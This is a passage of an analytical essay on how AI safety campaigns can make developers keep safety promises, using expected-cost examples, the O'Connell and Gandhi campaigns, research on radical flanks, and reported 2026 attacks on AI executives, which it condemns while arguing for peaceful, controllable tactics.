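| White House commitments | Each company | Nobody officially | Some embarrassment | Average score of 53% |
| Google's weapons pledge | Google | Employees and reporters | Anger among staff | Withdrawn after six and a half years |
| Anthropic's safety policy | Its board | Its own staff and outside reviewers | Criticism | Main promise now conditional |
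| Bangladesh Accord | Brands and unions together | Independent engineers | Arbitration and damages | About 85% of first dangers fixed in five years |

In the boycott example, the company has accepted a safety commitment that costs it $30 million a year, and a full boycott would cost it $200 million. Once the campaign has broken up, the managers put the chance of another boycott at 10%. Breaking the promise now has an expected cost of $20 million, so they break it. If the promise had been a contract with damages of $50 million, and the managers saw a 60% chance that somebody would notice the breach and win the case, the expected cost of breaking it would rise by $30 million to $50 million, and they would keep it.

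The chance of getting caught matters as much as the damages. If nobody inspects the company, and the managers think there is only a 10% chance that anyone could prove a breach, the same contract adds just $5 million to the expected cost of a breach, so they break the promise. This is why the Accord's engineers were important, and why a vague commitment to "adequate" testing would be weak even in a contract. Companies have kept most of their cage-free egg promises without such contracts, but campaigners can count cages and have stayed organised for years.

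Developers are also more likely to keep a promise if doing so is cheap. A $30 million commitment is easier to keep than a 30-day delay that costs $500 million. With the same 10% chance of another boycott and a 60% chance of losing in court, damages would have to exceed $800 million before managers accepted that delay. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is far too small, though the state can also make trouble for a company in other ways. If rivals' progress makes a delay more expensive every year, a contract that was strong enough when the company signed it may later be too weak.

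The party that can enforce the promise also has to be around years later and still want to enforce it. Boycotters can't sue over a public statement, and most will have lost interest by then. Large customers, such as hospitals or banks, are better placed. They could write a demand for outside testing into their contracts with a developer and name an arbitrator to settle disputes. Those contracts also have to be renewed every few years, so the customers could press the demand again without organizing another group campaign.

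## How threats escape the control of those who make them

A hospital that demands outside testing in its contract with an AI developer can drop the demand whenever it likes, but the leader of an angry crowd may not be able to send everyone home. A government that knows this may be more willing to negotiate with the leader, but the crowd may also riot against his wishes.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

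Schelling devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells an illustration from one of his later books, in which two climbers argue while roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can start dancing near the edge. The other knows she doesn't want to fall, but she might slip, so he has a reason to give in. Her threat is credible because she isn't fully in control, and that lack of control also puts her in danger.

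Suppose a safety commitment would cost an AI company $30 million and a riot outside its offices would cost it $200 million. A riot would do just as much harm to the campaign through injuries, arrests and lost support, and the commitment is worth only $60 million to the campaigners. So their leader would never order a riot, and the company knows it. But she could call a march with a 20% chance of turning into one. The company's expected loss from the march is $40 million, so it should agree to the commitment. The campaign's expected loss is also $40 million, which the leader might accept if she thought marching had better than a two-in-three chance of winning the commitment.

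In this example, the risk of a riot has to be above 15% to move the company. Above 30%, the march isn't worth holding even if it is certain to succeed. No organiser can judge the mood of a crowd that precisely. A march with a 5% chance of a riot is too safe to worry the company, but ten such marches have a 40% chance of producing at least one riot.

A responsible leader will appoint stewards and agree on the route with the police. If this cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, the company's expected loss falls to $10 million and it refuses the demand. So the better she protects her marchers, and the passers-by who never agreed to take the risk, the less effective this kind of threat becomes.

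### O'Connell at Clontarf

Daniel O'Connell, an Irish Catholic lawyer, faced this problem in 1843. He had already won once with an implied threat of unrest. In 1828 the voters of County Clare elected him to a Parliament in which Catholics could not sit, and Wellington's government, afraid of civil war in Ireland, admitted Catholics the following year.

O'Connell now aimed to repeal the Act of Union, which had abolished Ireland's parliament. He held dozens of open-air "monster meetings", and some newspapers reported a crowd of a million at Tara in August, probably a large exaggeration. He told his audiences to obey the law, but he also hinted that they would resist if the government attacked them. Robert Peel, by then prime minister, told the Commons that even civil war would be better than the break-up of the empire.

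O'Connell called the next great meeting for Sunday 8 October at Clontarf, just outside Dublin. The government had troops and warships ready, and waited to ban the meeting until Saturday afternoon, when people were already on the roads. O'Connell cancelled it within hours and sent riders to turn the crowds back, and nobody was killed.

A week later the authorities arrested him. A Dublin jury convicted him of conspiracy, and he spent about three months in prison before the House of Lords overturned the judgment. Peel could now be fairly sure O'Connell would back down if he faced soldiers, so later meetings were much less frightening. Some of O'Connell's younger followers, known as Young Ireland, left his association in 1846 when he insisted that members renounce force in all circumstances. He died the next year without winning repeal.

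Cancelling the Clontarf meeting may have hurt O'Connell less than this suggests. Many British politicians had favoured admitting Catholics to Parliament in 1829, but hardly any favoured repeal in 1843, and Peel might have refused it even after ten more meetings. He later made smaller concessions, such as nearly tripling the grant to Ireland's main Catholic seminary. Going ahead could also have been disastrous, since soldiers had killed about twenty Chartists at Newport only four years earlier. O'Connell was probably right to cancel, but he was wrong to rely on a threat that he would have to abandon as soon as the government tested it.

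### How control slips away

O'Connell's followers went home when he asked them to, but a single supporter who acts without orders can do a campaign great harm. Suppose each supporter has a one-in-a-million chance of attacking someone for the cause in a given year. With 10,000 supporters, the chance of at least one attack is about 1%. With 100,000 it is nearly 10%, and with a million it is 63%. A growing movement can therefore become more likely to produce an attack even if none of its supporters becomes more violent. The target may then doubt that the organisers could stop attacks after a concession, which makes conceding less attractive.

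Groups that share a cause also compete for members, donations and press coverage. Suppose one group holds lawful marches until reporters lose interest. A second group blocks a company's doors and gets on the news, and some of the first group's most committed members join it. If the first group copies the tactic to avoid losing more people, the second needs something more dramatic to stay ahead. Political scientists call this outbidding. It makes a settlement harder to reach, because any group that accepts a compromise lets its rivals accuse it of selling out.

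Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent global ban on superintelligence, grew out of a disagreement of this kind. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she had thrown out Stop AI's founders, Sam Kirchner and the hunger striker Guido Reichstadter, because they wanted to break the law. In London, Pull the Plug also uses methods that other groups reject. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes four members of the group disrupting a dinner where an executive from the chipmaker Nvidia was speaking.

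So far, though, PauseAI has grown without copying its rivals. Its weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. By comparison, Pull the Plug had about 300 members in total. When the news is alarming, a lawful group may not need a stunt to attract people.

Success can make demands grow. Supporters learn that threats work, and so do other groups, as Roosevelt feared when Randolph asked him for an executive order. People satisfied by a concession also tend to leave the campaign, so those who remain want more on average. After 1832 most middle-class reformers had the vote, and the Chartists carried on without them. Managers may foresee this. If they think granting the $30 million commitment adds a 20% chance of having to meet another demand for $100 million, conceding has an expected cost of $50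 million. They should then concede only if the chance of the $200 million harm is above 25%, rather than 15%.

Finally, the target can retaliate, as Peel did. In 2024 a British court sentenced five activists from the climate group Just Stop Oil to four or five years in prison for planning to block the M25 motorway around London, though judges later shortened the terms. Companies can dismiss staff who speak out, or monitor the people who protest against them. *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (Krištopaitytė, September 2026) reported on one such monitoring effort. A company whose employees have received death threats has good reason to look out for violence, but peaceful protesters may reasonably worry that it is watching them too.

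Repression tends to scare off people with jobs and families first, which leaves those with less to lose in control of a movement. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, warns that treating opposition to AI as a security threat would probably speed up any turn to violence. It argues that people with similar grievances have historically become violent when they suffered tangible harm and saw no lawful way to seek redress. The article draws on historical comparisons and doesn't test this theory, but O'Connell's experience fits it fairly well. Less than three years after the government banned the Clontarf meeting, some of his younger supporters refused to rule out force.

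### What violence does to public support

The best-known evidence on violence and votes comes from the American civil rights era. *Agenda Seeding* (Wasow 2020) compares presidential voting in counties near to and far from Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. According to a summary on the teaching site PoliSciData, the Democratic share of the vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% near nonviolent protests. These protests got the most favourable press coverage when the police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. When protesters started the violence, newspapers and politicians talked more about controlling crime and disorder.

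Wasow used rainfall to separate the effect of riots from that of local conditions, as Madestam and colleagues did for the Tea Party. Riots broke out in more than a hundred American cities after the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer people rioted where it rained. Wasow estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans and probably gave Richard Nixon that year's presidential election. Nixon won the popular vote by less than one percentage point, so even a small shift could have been decisive. But the estimate covers a wide range, and it is more certain that the violence helped the Republicans than that it changed who won.

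Other riots may have had different effects. The political scientist Ryan Enos told Blei that racial tension in the 1960s was near its highest level of the century, and that the destruction then was far greater than anything recent. Enos and two colleagues had also studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that local voters, both Black and white, became more willing to fund public schools afterwards.

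Psychologists' experiments on extreme tactics have produced results that seem to conflict. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff on movements including animal rights and opposition to Donald Trump. People who learned of harmful or highly disruptive protests identified less with the cause than people who learned of milder ones.

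But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) measured support for a moderate group separately. The 2,772 participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical aims alone had no such effect. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, but the group seemed more reasonable by comparison.

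A real protest gave a similar result. In November 2022, Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 for several days. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the campaign. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group that hadn't taken part, rose from about 50% to 53% in two weeks. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study had no comparison group that hadn't heard about the protest, so other news in those two weeks, including a UN climate summit, could account for some of the change.

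*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, found less consistent results. It used fake newspaper articles about a British campaign over university food and an American campaign against fracking, and varied whether the protests included a radical group. Among the 485 people who read about the food campaign, adding the radicals increased support for the moderates. Among the 455 who read about fracking, it only reduced support for the radicals. People who already sympathised with the anti-fracking cause reacted most strongly to the choice of tactics.

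Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked. Someone answering a survey can dislike Just Stop Oil and still support Friends of the Earth. A voter in 1968 who supported civil rights but feared riots could not separate the two when voting, because the same candidate stood for both the cause and, in many people's minds, the disorder. Moderates can gain from a radical flank only if the public can tell the two groups apart.

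The type of tactic matters even more for a campaign that wants a law. A blocked motorway makes people late and angry, but a riot or a firebomb makes them afraid, and they may start to care more about policing than about the protesters' demand. Simpson and colleagues found that descriptions of radical tactics made moderates look better, but their participants were reading about strangers and had nothing to fear. Someone whose street has burned could rate a peaceful group highly in a survey and still vote for a crackdown. The evidence is therefore reasonably encouraging about peaceful disruption by a separate group, and much less so about violence.

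### Threats and attacks connected with AI

Opponents of AI have been overwhelmingly peaceful. The first serious scare came on 21 November 2025, when OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* reported that police had received a call about a man making threats nearby. The man was Kirchner. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its money, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group had expelled him and alerted the police. When he disappeared the next day or soon after, it warned the major developers, though it said it knew of no specific threat. Goldman reported in April that Kirchner was still missing.

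Two attacks followed in April 2026. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data centre in his district, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". The Brazilian magazine Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported in late October that police had made no arrest.

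According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Prosecutors named the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, aged 20, and say he carried a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies. Nobody was injured, and he faces two state counts of attempted murder as well as the federal charges, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said at a July hearing that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

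Some incidents are easy to misread. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people over a shot fired from a car outside Altman's house. Thubron, in *Sam Altman's San Francisco home targeted by Molotov cocktail and gunfire*, reported that officers booked them for negligent discharge of a gun and gave no sign that the shot was related to AI. On 15 April a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. He said he had come to warn someone, and police didn't arrest him. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026), in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, found records of several other threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

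According to Exame, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, classed both April attacks as terrorism but found no link between the attackers and no organisation directing them. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* also cautions that two incidents don't establish a unified movement. Neither attacker was in a position to bargain, and nobody could have granted an anonymous gunman's demands in return for a promise that the shooting would stop.

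The AI safety groups quickly condemned the attack on Altman. The Future of Life Institute called it "utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. He had never held a role at PauseAI or attended its events, and the group banned him after the attack. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting after being told it would.

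The attack's effect on public opinion is unclear. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, found online sympathy for the attacker, including one commenter who wanted such attacks every night, but people who post such comments are a small and unusual group. No known survey measured the same people's views of AI safety groups before and after the attack, as Ostarek and colleagues' survey did for Friends of the Earth. PauseAI's sign-ups surged that August and September, so the attack evidently didn't stop people from joining, but the surge might have been larger without the attack.

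### Do dire warnings invite violence?

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some figures in Silicon Valley blamed AI's critics for the attack. They have a serious argument. Most people think it is right to use force against someone about to commit murder. If superintelligent AI is likely to kill everyone, and marches and petitions aren't stopping it, a frightened person may conclude that attacking its builders is self-defence. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* recounts that Kirchner had said letting OpenAI build superintelligence was "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved. Investigators found online writings in which Moreno-Gama warned of human extinction.

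Most people who give these warnings also reject violence, but someone who reaches a million people can't expect all of them to accept both messages. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. The American anti-abortion movement is a precedent. Most of its members are peaceful, but many believe that clinics kill children, and extremists who shared that belief have murdered at least 11 people.

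But the warnings may be true, and if they are, keeping quiet would leave millions of people ignorant of a danger to their lives to avoid provoking a very small number of them. *You can't trust violence*, a LessWrong post written after the attack, calls it a double standard to blame people who raise the alarm about AI. Environmentalists have warned far more people about catastrophe for far longer. A few extremists among them have burned buildings and driven spikes into trees, but the movement has produced very little violence against people.

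The post also argues that violence wouldn't achieve its aims. It would discredit the movement and give governments a reason to suppress dissent and make AI policy in secret. Killing one executive wouldn't stop his company, let alone its rivals. The anti-abortion murders support this, since Congress passed a law protecting access to clinics in 1994, the year after an extremist shot a doctor. Someone who believes the direst warnings therefore has a practical reason to oppose violence as well as a moral one.

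PauseAI goes further and says that peaceful groups prevent violence, because without them frightened people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, takes a similar view. He told Goldman that the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. Peaceful groups may prevent violence in general, but the man accused of attacking Altman had found both PauseAI and Stop AI, and if the charges are right, neither their rules nor their peaceful campaigns stopped him.

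AI executives also contribute to the fear. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that advanced AI could pose existential risks to humanity. Experts interviewed in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) worried that companies' habit of describing disruptive AI as inevitable can make people desperate. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found growing frustration online with companies and governments that seem indifferent to how AI affects people's lives. Fear is probably more dangerous when people also believe that lawful action can't help.

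Dire warnings probably raise the risk of violence slightly. That is a reason to give them carefully, but not a good enough reason to stop. Speakers can explain why violence wouldn't help, suggest useful things to do instead, and avoid describing named employees as murderers. After the attack, Altman wrote that much criticism of the industry came from sincere concern, but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to The Indian Express' *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's house*.

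### Keeping a threat under control

Organisers can't control everyone who agrees with them, but they can decide whom to work with. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, volunteers for Martin Luther King's campaign had to sign a card promising to refrain from violence of "fist, tongue, or heart". PauseAI US volunteers sign a similar agreement to follow the law and stay nonviolent. Its organisers also turn away signs that show blood or could sound like a threat, and somebody at each protest makes sure the crowd isn't blocking the pavement.

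Members may still break such rules. Stop AI was committed to nonviolence from the start, and one of its founders renounced it. But the rule gave the group a clear reason to expel him and go to the police within days, and the group's warning gave the companies time to protect their staff. A rule also helps a target judge whether the people it is dealing with can keep a promise.

A narrow demand also helps keep members patient. Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban, which no single developer can grant, so no concession from one company will satisfy the group. Frustrated members may then conclude that only harsher methods are left. A movement can still want a worldwide ban and ask each company for something smaller, as long as it says which demand its threat is meant to enforce.

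Organisers should also announce in advance what will end the action, and promise not to add demands for a stated time. In the earlier example, the company's managers saw a 20% chance that agreeing would bring another demand for $100 million. If the promise cuts that chance to 5%, the expected cost of conceding falls from $50 million to $35 million, and the managers should agree if they put the chance of the harm above 17.5%. Organisers can also point to the promise when supporters want to press on after a win.

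Someone must have the authority to call the action off, as Randolph did in 1941, and if several groups are involved, they need to agree on that person before it starts. Using this authority can hurt the leader. In February 1922, during Mohandas Gandhi's campaign of non-cooperation with British rule, a crowd in the Indian village of Chauri Chaura burned a police station and killed more than twenty officers, and Gandhi suspended the campaign nationwide. Many of his allies were furious, and the British arrested him the next month. But he kept his reputation for meaning what he said about nonviolence, and in 1930 he led an even larger campaign.

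Gandhi's followers could refuse to buy British cloth or work for British officials, so he had something to threaten besides disorder. O'Connell had little except the size of his crowds. A campaign against an AI company doesn't have to depend on crowds. A march with a 20% chance of a riot would cost the company in the example an expected $40 million, and it would lose the same amount if 200,000 subscribers each cancelled a $200 subscription. The subscribers can put their names on a list and end the boycott on an agreed date, and nobody gets hurt if the company refuses.
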